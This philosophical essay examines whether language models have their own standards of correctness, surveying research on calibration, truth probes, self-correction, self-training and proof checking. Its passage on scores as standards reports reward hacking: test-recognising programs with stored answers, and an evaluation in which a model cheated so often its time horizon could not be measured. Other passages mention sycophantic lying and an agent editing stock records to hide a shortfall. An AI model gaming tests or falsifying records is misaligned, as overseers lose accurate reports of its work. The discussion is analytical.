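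An external check tests a model's answer against something independent of the text and the raters. A machine could lay out 68 bricks and 57 bricks, count them all, and give the model a reward of 1 if its answer matches the count and 0 otherwise. Only "125" earns the reward, whatever the town writes or believes. Developers have used checks like this, such as running a program or comparing a final answer with a known result, to make models much better at programming and mathematics. But a check sets a standard only for what it tests. If the machine checks only the total, a model that gets 125 through two mistakes that cancel out has made no error by that standard.

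*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between the first two objectives. When a model learns to predict text, likelihood drives the changes to its weights, even when a likely reply is also suitable. Fine-tuning tends to remove unsuitable replies *because* they are unsuitable. On this view, models with different training therefore perform different tasks, even if they produce the same words.

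Most chatbots have been through more than one kind of training. The part of the network that carries digits in addition, for example, may have survived the first stage because it helped predict text, the second because raters liked the totals, and the third because the totals passed a check. Each stage provides a different standard of correctness, and where these standards disagree, there may be no fact about which one applies to that part.

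### Ratings and the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tuning a model on human preferences can give its internal states a standard of correctness that concerns the world.

A language model's states carry information about things outside the text, because people wrote the text and what they wrote depended on what they had dealt with. The model's connection with enriched uranium is therefore indirect, but so is most people's, since they have only read or heard about it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes the same point about Aristotle, whom we know only through texts and testimony.

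Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken, so a state needs more than information to be correct or incorrect. The second part of the argument is that tuning gives the model's internal states the *function* of carrying information. Raters commonly have instructions to prefer truthful answers. If they follow these instructions, rewards depend partly on the facts, and training strengthens the internal states that help the model answer correctly. When the tuned model gives a false answer, it fails at something training selected it to do. It may fail often, like a frog that jumps at every shadow, and still have states that are supposed to track the facts.

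More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text can have the same effect in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict more text with fewer resources than one that memorises sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that it encoded whether each square was the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When they altered this encoding so that one of the opponent's discs counted as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the encoding has the function of tracking the board, and is wrong when it doesn't match the board.

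The argument that Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, discuss points the other way. They grant that the states of a language model may represent the world and ask whether any of them are beliefs. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without getting anything wrong. Someone who *believes* it has a defective belief, however much it helps her confidence in the kitchen. For belief, the standard is truth. The argument about models that have learned only from text then runs as follows:

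1. Training adjusts such a model so that its probabilities match the text in its data.
2. So its internal states are supposed to help it match the text, and are defective only if they do this badly.
3. A representation of the world may help it to match the text. But if a simpler and false representation helped more, the false one would be doing exactly what it was supposed to do.
4. So truth is not the standard for any of these states, and none of them is a belief.

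Othello shows how step 3 could apply. Suppose the players kept the board in their heads and all misremembered the same corner in the same way. A network that encoded the board as they remembered it would predict their moves better than one that encoded the real position, so training would favour encoding the misremembered board.

The argument may rule out too much, though. Evolution favoured the toad's states because they helped toads to reproduce, and it would have favoured false ones that helped more. If that were enough to show that truth isn't the standard for a state, natural selection could never have produced a creature with beliefs. Teleosemanticists reply that something can have its own function while serving a further one. A heart that pumps badly is defective at pumping, even though it pumps only for the sake of survival. Similarly, the Othello encoding could have the function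 of tracking the board, even though it does so for the sake of predicting moves. That seems right where the network succeeded because it got the board right, but Hofweber and colleagues' argument applies in full where the records share a mistake and the network succeeded by copying it. Ordinary text contains many cases of both kinds.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves think the argument fails for many models. Truth could become part of what a model's internal states are for if the model is tuned for truthfulness, connected to a camera, or trained on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. They apply the same reasoning to consistency. People ought to avoid contradicting themselves because the world they learn about contains no contradictions. The internet contains many, so a model that has to match it has no reason to be consistent until it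 also acquires the aim of being truthful.

They also raise the main difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière, which is that a rater rewards what she *believes* to be true. In the town, raters who carefully followed an instruction to reward only true totals would reward 115. Someone could reply that truth still explains most of the raters' approvals, as flies explain most of the toad's meals. But this reply depends on how good the raters are, and it is weakest on questions that people find hard to judge.

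### If the outputs mean nothing

All of this assumes that a model's output has meaning and so can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words used on a particular occasion have a literal meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else sees this and assumes she means the equipment. Her statement is still false, because she meant the animal. They then generalise. Any string of marks has indefinitely many possible interpretations, so even an unambiguous word needs a speaker whose intentions connect it with one set of conventions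 and not another. These intentions can be implicit, and a child can have them without having the concept of meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model lacks even implicit intentions. It receives text in fragments chosen for efficient processing, which often don't correspond to words, and it encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the equipment. Since its training consists of predicting fragments, any intentions it did have would be about fragments. We read its output as if a competent speaker had written it, as we might read a sentence that an ant had accidentally traced in the sand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". If they are right, a chatbot that answers "115" when asked to add 68 and 57 hasn't made a false statement, because its output doesn't state anything.

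Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a model's words can get their meaning from the history of use behind the words in its training data, a view that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss at length. People's words can get their meaning in a similar way. For example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. When she repeats the claim, her false statement is still about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him.

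Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name takes an intention too. Saul Kripke noted that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he isn't using it to refer to the emperor. This shows that a speaker can break the link with earlier use by intending something new, but it is less clear that a speaker without such an intention needs a further one to keep the link.

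The claim about "bat" is also too strong. The word may enter the network in the same form each time, but the network then combines it with information from the surrounding text, so its encoding after a sentence about caves differs from its encoding after one about cricket. This difference can affect what the model prints next, though it doesn't amount to an intention to refer to the animal.

In another argument, they imagine a community whose language has the grammar and statistics of English but different meanings. A model trained on its writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights don't depend on meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the example, because on their view a word's meaning comes from its history, not from the model's weights.

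Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right about statements, some performances could still be incorrect. A robot that lays out 115 bricks for two walls that need 125 has laid out too few, even if it has said nothing.

### When the score becomes the standard

Developers want a model to do a task, but they can reward only what they measure. Suppose they ask for a program that adds, and test it on a thousand pairs of numbers below 57. The following program passes every test:

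if x < 57 and y < 57, return x + y; otherwise, return 5

A program that computes quus gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and returns 5 otherwise. Nobody would write this by accident, but a realistic equivalent is a program that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. If such programs earn the reward in training, then training strengthens whatever in the model produces them. On a teleosemantic account, a model that goes on to write another one is doing what training selected it for, so it isn't malfunctioning. By that standard, the model performs worse when it writes a program that attempts the task but fails one test.

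A June 2026 evaluation shows how much the difference between score and task can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

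METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reported that excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had too little data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

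The model did the same things on all three counts, but METR judged the runs by a different standard each time, and the result varied more than twentyfold. The evaluation doesn't show which standard, if any, was the model's own. METR measured how often the model cheated, and a model might cheat because training had rewarded similar shortcuts, because it misunderstood the rules, or because it imitated programmers who take shortcuts.

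A trained system's standard may also be something other than its score. Evolution selected for reproduction without making people calculate their fitness. Training that selects for a score could similarly make a model concerned with whether programs work, because working programs earned the reward most of the time. To find out, researchers would need a case where writing a working program doesn't earn the reward. They could give the model a faulty test that rejects a correct program, and see whether it corrupts the program to pass or leaves it alone and reports the fault. If the model reported the fault and left the program alone even when passing would earn more, it would be treating the test as evidence about the task.

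### Who chose the objective

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that whatever competence with meaning a language model appears to have derives from human experience and human norms. Their definition of a hallucination reflects this. In a given situation, a model hallucinates if it produces a claim that a suitably well-informed person couldn't have drawn from reliable human sources:

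the model's claims ⊄ the claims the person could draw

On this definition, a false claim is not a hallucination if the human sources contain the same mistake. The norm is therefore derived, because the benchmark is human.

The way we check chatbots doesn't settle whether training can also leave a system with a norm of its own. It might, even if someone else chose the objective. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes over many generations, and decided which dogs were good at herding. Those purposes explain why a young sheepdog has a standard for herding, but the dog now applies that standard itself, unlike a thermometer, which is only judged by its maker's. When a sheep straggles, the dog notices the gap in the flock, circles back, and is restless until it has closed the gap. It may do the same with a group of children when no shepherd is about.

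The choice of objective matters more when the designers can keep changing it. Dennett described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and also a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is an error. If an owner in Panama picks the machine because it takes that coin, accepting it becomes correct, though the machine hasn't changed. With a language model, developers can change the model too. If they retrained one to add as the town does, "115" would become what its latest training selected for. Because the developers could change what counts as correct by the model's training whenever they wished, the standard seems to be theirs rather than the model's.

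An external check limits developers' power over a model's norms. Developers decide whether to train a model on sums and whether to use the machine that counts bricks, but not what total the machine will reach. If they too expected 115, its count would show that they were wrong along with the model. So although the model acquires the norm of adding correctly through their choice, they don't determine which answers meet it. The model could in principle use the same check against its developers, by counting the bricks again and refusing to change its answer when they tell it that the total is 115.

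## How well current systems judge their own outputs

A model that defended 125 against its own developers would need some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have looked for this ability in models' reported confidence, their internal activity, and how they respond when asked to check their work. Some have also trained models on the models' own verdicts, without providing correct answers.

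### Confidence in an answer

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, showed it the question and its answer again, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability the model assigned to "True" as its confidence in the answer. This is also an output probability, but for the model's verdict on the answer rather than for the answer itself.

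Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. These models also judged an answer better after seeing several of their other answers to the same question. The researchers trained some models to estimate, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These estimates were somewhat useful on new kinds of question, but less well calibrated.

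Turning a model into a chatbot can make its calibration worse. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions. The gap grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it.

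Harder tests show far larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), experts wrote thousands of difficult questions, and models had to give a confidence level with each answer. The leading models of the time got fewer than one in ten right, and their calibration errors were above 70 per cent on a version of the measure that gives large gaps more weight. But the organisers had removed questions that existing models could answer, which left many that models answer wrongly with high confidence. The gap on ordinary questions is therefore probably much smaller.

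Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training, the first of which is learning from text. To avoid producing false statements, a model must be able to tell them from true ones, and for some facts it can't. A stranger's name doesn't indicate her birthday, so a model that has hardly ever seen the date can only produce a plausible one.

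The second stage is grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with confidence q in its best guess then expects q points from guessing and none from declining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a threshold t and take off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from guessing becomes

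q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 90 per cent confident expects 0.6 points from answering, and one that is 50 per cent confident expects to lose a point.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The older model scores higher if only right answers count, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives it −51 points per 100 questions, compared with −4 for the newer one.

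*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. One of them, *Humanity's Last Exam*, does publish calibration errors next to its scores. The paper adds that training on human ratings, which often favour confident answers, also discourages models from expressing uncertainty. Some testers have changed how they score answers. In November 2025, the research firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a test on which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. Only three models scored above zero in its first results.

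A model may state an answer flatly when its confidence is only 0.2, because its training rewarded guessing. Its estimate is then fine, but the model uses it badly. The newer OpenAI model apparently makes better use of its estimates, since it declined to answer half the questions and its errors fell by two thirds. This is some progress towards meeting the requirement that a system respond to its own errors, but it doesn't settle whose standard the model applies, because developers who reward a model for not answering below a confidence threshold have chosen that threshold.

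### Signals inside the model

A model might also register an error and print the answer anyway. To find out, researchers record the numbers inside a network while it processes a statement, and fit a formula to them called a probe:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, or stage, of the network's calculation. Researchers choose w and b so that statements they have labelled true get high scores and the others get low ones. One simple choice of w is the average h for true statements minus the average h for false ones.

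True sentences are often more likely text, so a probe for truth could score well by detecting likelihood instead. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried to separate truth from likelihood in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They trained one probe on text unrelated to truth that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The probe could distinguish true statements from false ones to some extent when the true ones were also more likely, but it generally did badly otherwise.

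Marks and Tegmark also used statements whose likelihood as text is a poor guide to their truth. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "Paris" and "France" occur together so often that it may well be likelier text than the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Japan". Probes trained on both plain and negated statements handled such cases. Finally, Marks and Tegmark shifted h along the direction w while a model processed a false statement, which made the model more likely to label the statement true. So the direction influenced the model's labels as well as helping the researchers predict them.

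Later work supports the separation with some qualifications. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at each layer on plain factual statements and tested them on negated ones. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. Between the fourth and tenth layers, however, they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring false ones above true ones, as one would expect if the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France" and the probe ignores "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A probe can therefore do very well on plain statements while tracking something much closer to association than to truth, and only a test that separates the two will reveal this.

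Larger and more capable models do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on the small model Llama-2-7B failed to generalize to new statements on any of six topics, while probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct worked for both affirmative and negative statements.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have one internal signal for truth or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of several tasks on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that the probes' directions had almost nothing in common. But it mainly used the last layer, where the model is about to produce the next piece of text, and a general signal might have been easier to find in earlier layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied a model ten times that size. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well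 on the other four, and a probe trained on all the data worked on every type.

However, probes trained on the five types missed sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please the user. They caught it much better in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in models that developers trained further as chatbots. This matters for Pettit's test of whether a model gives way to a user for the sake of accuracy. If a chatbot has the right total but prints "115" because the user insists, a probe trained on plain facts may not detect the falsehood. The chatbot might encode that kind of falsehood differently, or it might no longer treat what the user wants to hear as false, and we can't tell which from the probes.

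The shift that Marks and Tegmark produced is the best evidence here for an internal state that can conflict with a model's output and influence what it prints next. A system with such a state could respond to its own errors. But their experiment changed how a model labelled statements, not whether it revised its own drafts, so the comparison with the tailor's discontent is incomplete.

It is also unclear whether the standard is truth or general agreement. People agree about where Paris is, so statements about cities can't distinguish the two. If researchers in the no-carry town labelled sums by its arithmetic, they might find an equally clear direction on which "68 + 57 = 115" scored high.

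### Asking a model to check its work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, find problems with the answer and then improve it. They gave the models no information about whether the first answer was right. After two rounds of this, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on school maths problems and much worse on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

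| Percentage of questions | School maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8.8 | 39.8 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| Right at the end | 74.7 | 41.8 |

Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose to 84.3 per cent.

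On the maths questions, GPT-3.5 changed about two thirds of its wrong answers and only about an eighth of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with three times as many right answers as wrong ones and because more than half of its changes to wrong answers led to another wrong answer. The difference in rates doesn't show that it noticed its errors. A model that gives 115 on one attempt and 125 on the next will often change its answer if it simply tries again, and answers that vary like this are more likely to be wrong. On the common-sense questions, it changed more than half of its right answers, perhaps because a request to find problems implies that there are some.

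Developers then began to train models to correct their own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used rewards that depended on whether the answers were correct. Before the training, when the model made a second attempt at competition problems, it changed 4.6 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8 per cent from right to wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 5.8 and 1.4 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Responding to error also requires repairing wrong answers, and the model got only a little better at that.

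Reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer, can learn to go back over their work when they are rewarded mainly for correct final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) this way and gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it began to stop and re-examine its earlier steps.

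It is less certain how much these second looks achieve. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching an answer, and found that they mostly confirmed the answer and seldom changed it. Training on examples with more of this reflection improved a model's first answers but did little for its ability to correct wrong ones. A model should confirm its right answers, but if it confirms nearly every answer, it isn't checking them.

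Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) comes closer to showing what triggers a correction. Tsui put identical errors in a user's message and in a model's own earlier output. On average, 14 models without reasoning training failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's output removed most of this difference.

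The models could evidently find these errors, but nothing made them check their own work for them. Tsui's result weakens the claim that language models can't detect errors at all, but it also shows that a correction may have little to do with the error itself. It would still help to know how often "Wait" leads a model to change a right answer. DeepSeek's model learned to check its work from rewards that someone else defined, so it is an open question whether its checks serve a standard of its own.

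### Training on agreement

If a model judged its own answers well enough, developers could use its verdicts as rewards and would not need an answer key. The most popular method is a majority vote, in which the model answers each question many times and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Zuo and colleagues used a version of this method, called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), to raise one model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Both scores are based on the model's most common answer to each problem.

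A run that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* shows what can happen if the training goes on for longer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, and a collection of 17,398 competition-style problems. Each step went as follows:

1. The model answers 16 problems, 32 times each.
2. For each problem, the most common final answer counts as the right one.
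3. Every response that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely, and the next step begins with new problems.

At first, training a model on its own votes worked about as well as training on the real answers. Accuracy on three other sets of competition problems rose at a similar rate in both runs. The model trained on its own votes peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about three quarters of the other run's final performance.

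Then its average reward jumped and its accuracy on the other problems collapsed. When Shafayat and colleagues read the responses, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This strategy always earns the reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. The run trained on real answers kept improving slowly.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out why the votes have this tendency. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer. If the training program fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new share would be

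p′ = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far the training allows the model to move. Suppose that a model answers "115" 40 per cent of the time, "125" 35 per cent of the time, and other numbers otherwise. With k at about 2.7, the share of "115" rises to 64 per cent, then 83, then 93. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is correct.

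Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers comes close to stipulating that its most likely answer is correct. An unusual response can still fail to match the vote, but the majority can't be wrong, because its vote is the standard. Asking the model 32 times is like Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Agreement therefore doesn't meet the requirement that a system be able to go wrong regularly and with high confidence. Accuracy fell only when measured against the answer key, which the training didn't use.

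### When the votes help and when they fail

The collapse doesn't always happen. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 919 problems from past competitions, it did as well as one trained on real answers for ten passes through the set. It also stayed stable for three passes on the easiest third of the larger collection. It did well at first on another, simpler collection of 12,000 problems, but collapsed after more than two passes.

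He et al. varied only the number of problems. With the smaller model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but on 512 or more the model began to earn rewards without getting better. On the full collection, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. This is probably because on a small set the model soon gives the same answer to a problem each time it tries it. All its responses then earn the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the responses differ, and the model can easily make them match by giving a single stock answer.

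More surprisingly, voting helps even on problems where the majority is wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems, and it improved on other problems even though the majority was initially wrong on nearly all 32. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A training step combines adjustments from many problems, and one problem's adjustment accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answers it. If the wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while those of the right votes add up.

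They tested this by corrupting the rewards and comparing the resulting adjustment with the one correct rewards would have produced. Their measure is 1 if the two adjustments point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. When they reversed a fifth of the rewards at random, the measure stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and with nearly a third reversed by that rule, it was slightly negative. The damage therefore came from a pattern the errors shared rather than from the number of errors.

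Haugeland required the results in a test to come from skills that don't share a fault, and these figures show how much that matters for training. In the town where nobody carries when adding, every wrong total would come from the same mistake, and voting on the answers would reinforce it. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect voting to fail where many people hold the same misconception.

Their runs lasted only 20 steps, far too few to reach the point where the longer runs broke down. Even in that time, training on votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training on the answer key raised it to 84.5 per cent. They also used 256 problems per step, whereas Shafayat and colleagues used 16. They estimate, for a different model, that the shared part of the signal begins to dominate at around 40 or 50 problems, so using only 16 may have contributed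 to the earlier collapse.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models could learn mathematics and science from rewards of this kind but Llama models could not. The Llama models earned full rewards sooner, often through steps that didn't support their answers. Rahman and colleagues got a small Llama model to learn by first training it on more mathematical text and on worked examples of reasoning. So whether a model can improve by judging its own outputs depends heavily on what it has already learned from people's reasoning.

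Developers have tried to make it harder for a model's answers to agree without being correct. Shafayat and colleagues used only the original model's votes to decide which answers counted as right, so the model in training could no longer change that standard, and training became more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. In its tests, ordinary voting became much less accurate as training went on, but voting across the two versions did not. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not a mistake the model makes with either wording, such as a misunderstanding of addition.

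Directly rewarding confidence leads to odder results. He and colleagues rewarded a model for the probability it assigned to its whole response. Each additional fragment of text lowers that probability, so the model learned to write very short answers. When they instead rewarded its average confidence across fragments, it filled its responses with repetition.

Self-judging worked better in an experiment where answers were easy to check. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find, but testing one takes a single calculation. The model marked its own solutions right or wrong and learned from the marks. Around step 200, its marking got worse for a while as it found wrong solutions that passed its own check, but the marking then recovered and the solutions kept improving. He and colleagues count this as an external reward because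 it relies on arithmetic. But the model still does the arithmetic, so a model that never carries digits when adding could keep marking its wrong solutions right throughout training.

### What a proof checker adds

With an external check, something other than the model decides whether its output is correct. In mathematics, the strictest such check in common use is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for proofs. Someone formalises a theorem and its proof by writing them in the language, and a fairly small program tests whether each step follows from the definitions and from what is already proved. It accepts a proof that 68 + 57 = 125 and rejects any attempt to prove that the sum is 115. The result doesn't depend on how confident the writer was or how many others agree.

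In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research-level problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. This is a serious limit because a model can write proofs much faster than experts can read them.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows a limit on how well current systems judge their own outputs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company has formalised "many of the proofs" in Lean and will add more. Free Press Journal reports that the company warns that some of the others could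 contain issues and promises to publish corrections. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised on the release have not endorsed the findings.

The same model produced some proofs that Lean has accepted and others that it hasn't. Readers no longer need to rely on the model's reasoning or an expert's careful review to know that the steps in the accepted proofs hold. The rest have been checked only by the model and by whatever human review has been done so far, so they could still contain errors, though some may be just as sound.

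Models can also do the formalising. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the version of Astra used to obtain an earlier set of ten results also put each argument into Lean. When a model submits a proof, learns that a step has failed, and repairs that step, it changes its work because something was wrong with it. This meets the demand for a response to error better than any change a model makes when it is simply told to look again. The checker accepts a proof with no gaps at the first attempt, so the model has no reason to revise it and introduce an error.

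Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as written. If the formal version leaves out a condition, the proof can pass without solving the problem mathematicians had in mind. If someone defined "+" as quus, Lean would correctly accept a proof that 68 + 57 = 5, because that follows from the definition. To find out whether the definition matches the addition they meant, people have to read it themselves or rely on a model to compare it with ordinary mathematical usage, and there is no proof checker for that comparison.

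## What a body and an environment would add

A robot with an arm could lay out 68 bricks and 57 bricks, count them, and find that a "+" that gives 5 as the total is no use for ordering bricks. A body gives an animal several things at once, and accounts of norms differ in which ones they require, so examples like this don't by themselves show that language models lack norms of their own because they lack bodies. Five things that a body provides matter here: results that the system didn't write itself, several independent routes to the same object, lasting consequences of its own acts, something of its own to lose, and partners to coordinate with.

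Suppose an agent built on a language model orders materials for a builder. It never carries when it adds, so for two walls that need 68 and 57 bricks, it orders 115. The agent has no body, but it acts on a live ordering system, so money leaves an account and a lorry delivers the bricks.

### What each account needs

Bickhard's account of error needs results that the system can't set itself. If a frog could decide whether its tongue came back empty, it would never have to register a miss. Haugeland's account needs such results too, because if a system can freely change its reports, they never have to conflict. Software can supply these results. A program runs or crashes regardless of what its author expected, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof in the same way. The ordering agent gets a result of this kind when the yard's stock system shows a shortfall. The result can be non-physical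 as long as the agent can't alter it. An agent with permission to edit the stock figures could remove the shortfall by adding ten bricks to the record.

A robot can lack such results even though it has a body. Practice on real hardware is slow, so developers sometimes let a robot practise in a world model, a network that predicts what each movement would do. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a robot's control policy may exploit errors in the world model, which inflates estimates of the policy's success, so world models can't replace measurements of what physically happens. If the world model was never trained on a sleeve that snags, for instance, the robot may learn to fold shirts with a quick tug that works only in the prediction. A simulator that follows the laws of physics is a better substitute. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept its results as physical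 evidence, although they note that it only approximates contact between objects.

Haugeland's tests also require several independent routes to the same object. The kitchen robot could discover its mistake about the mug because its camera and its gripper don't go wrong for the same reasons. The ordering agent could compare the supplier's invoice with the stock figure, but if the stock system copies its figure from the invoice, the two will agree even when the lorry arrives ten bricks short. A count typed in by someone at the yard would be a separate route. So software can have independent routes if someone arranges for its records to come from different sources, whereas sight and touch are largely independent without such planning.

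Lasting consequences matter to Brandom because a commitment binds a speaker only if it limits what she can do later, and to Haugeland because his scientist can't carry on as before once her framework has failed. Software can act with lasting consequences too. The agent has spent the builder's money, and it can't unsend an email. Software differs in that developers can often let it try things on a copy first. Zhou and colleagues observe that self-improvement in digital environments relies on easy trial and error, while a robot's mistakes can break its parts or injure someone. They add that a robot gets only partial and noisy traces of what happened, so it may have more trouble than a program working out why it failed.

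An agent's action can have consequences for the world without having any for the agent. If the developer starts a fresh copy every morning with no record of the previous day's order, the missing bricks affect only the builder.

Enactivists, Haugeland and Smith all require the system to have something of its own to lose, though they have different losses in mind. An ordinary robot hardly meets this requirement better than a program does. Its battery runs down and its motors wear out, but its work doesn't produce or repair them, and technicians can replace them while the robot is switched off. Even the homeostatic robots only kept a variable within bounds that their designer had chosen. Software that maintained itself might come closer to meeting the requirement than a robot that relied entirely on technicians.

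The accounts of Kusch, Brandom and Pettit require an agent to have partners, which are the easiest thing to give software. Language models already talk to people and to each other, and in naming games they settle on shared conventions. But having someone to talk to is not enough. In *Semi-Participants*, Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov distinguish full participants in a practice, who can renegotiate its norms when something goes wrong, from "semi-participants", who only handle its words. A model can produce instructions for boiling water and check whether they are coherent, but in their view this is self-evaluation within a frame that people have fixed. A cook changes the frame if, after an argument with another cook, she changes what she counts as properly made tea.

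That distinction is useful, but it sets a high bar. An apprentice who can't yet change any of the kitchen's standards can still accept that the tea is too weak and make it again. Bickhard (2017), in *Robot sociality*, asks a different question, whether a robot's social life could be genuine or only a simulation. Bickhard thinks the difference matters, partly because a simulation might lack the potential to develop that genuine social relations have. It might seem not to matter, because simulating the running of a program is running it, and a good enough simulation of social life might likewise be social life. But the ordering agent, for example, might apologise convincingly to the yard worker every week for the same ten bricks without their relationship developing.

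### Three systems compared

The table below compares the ordering agent with a model that only exchanges text and with a robot that learns from its own attempts. It describes common setups, but developers could set up any of these systems differently.

| | Text-only model | Agent on live computer systems | Robot that learns from its attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
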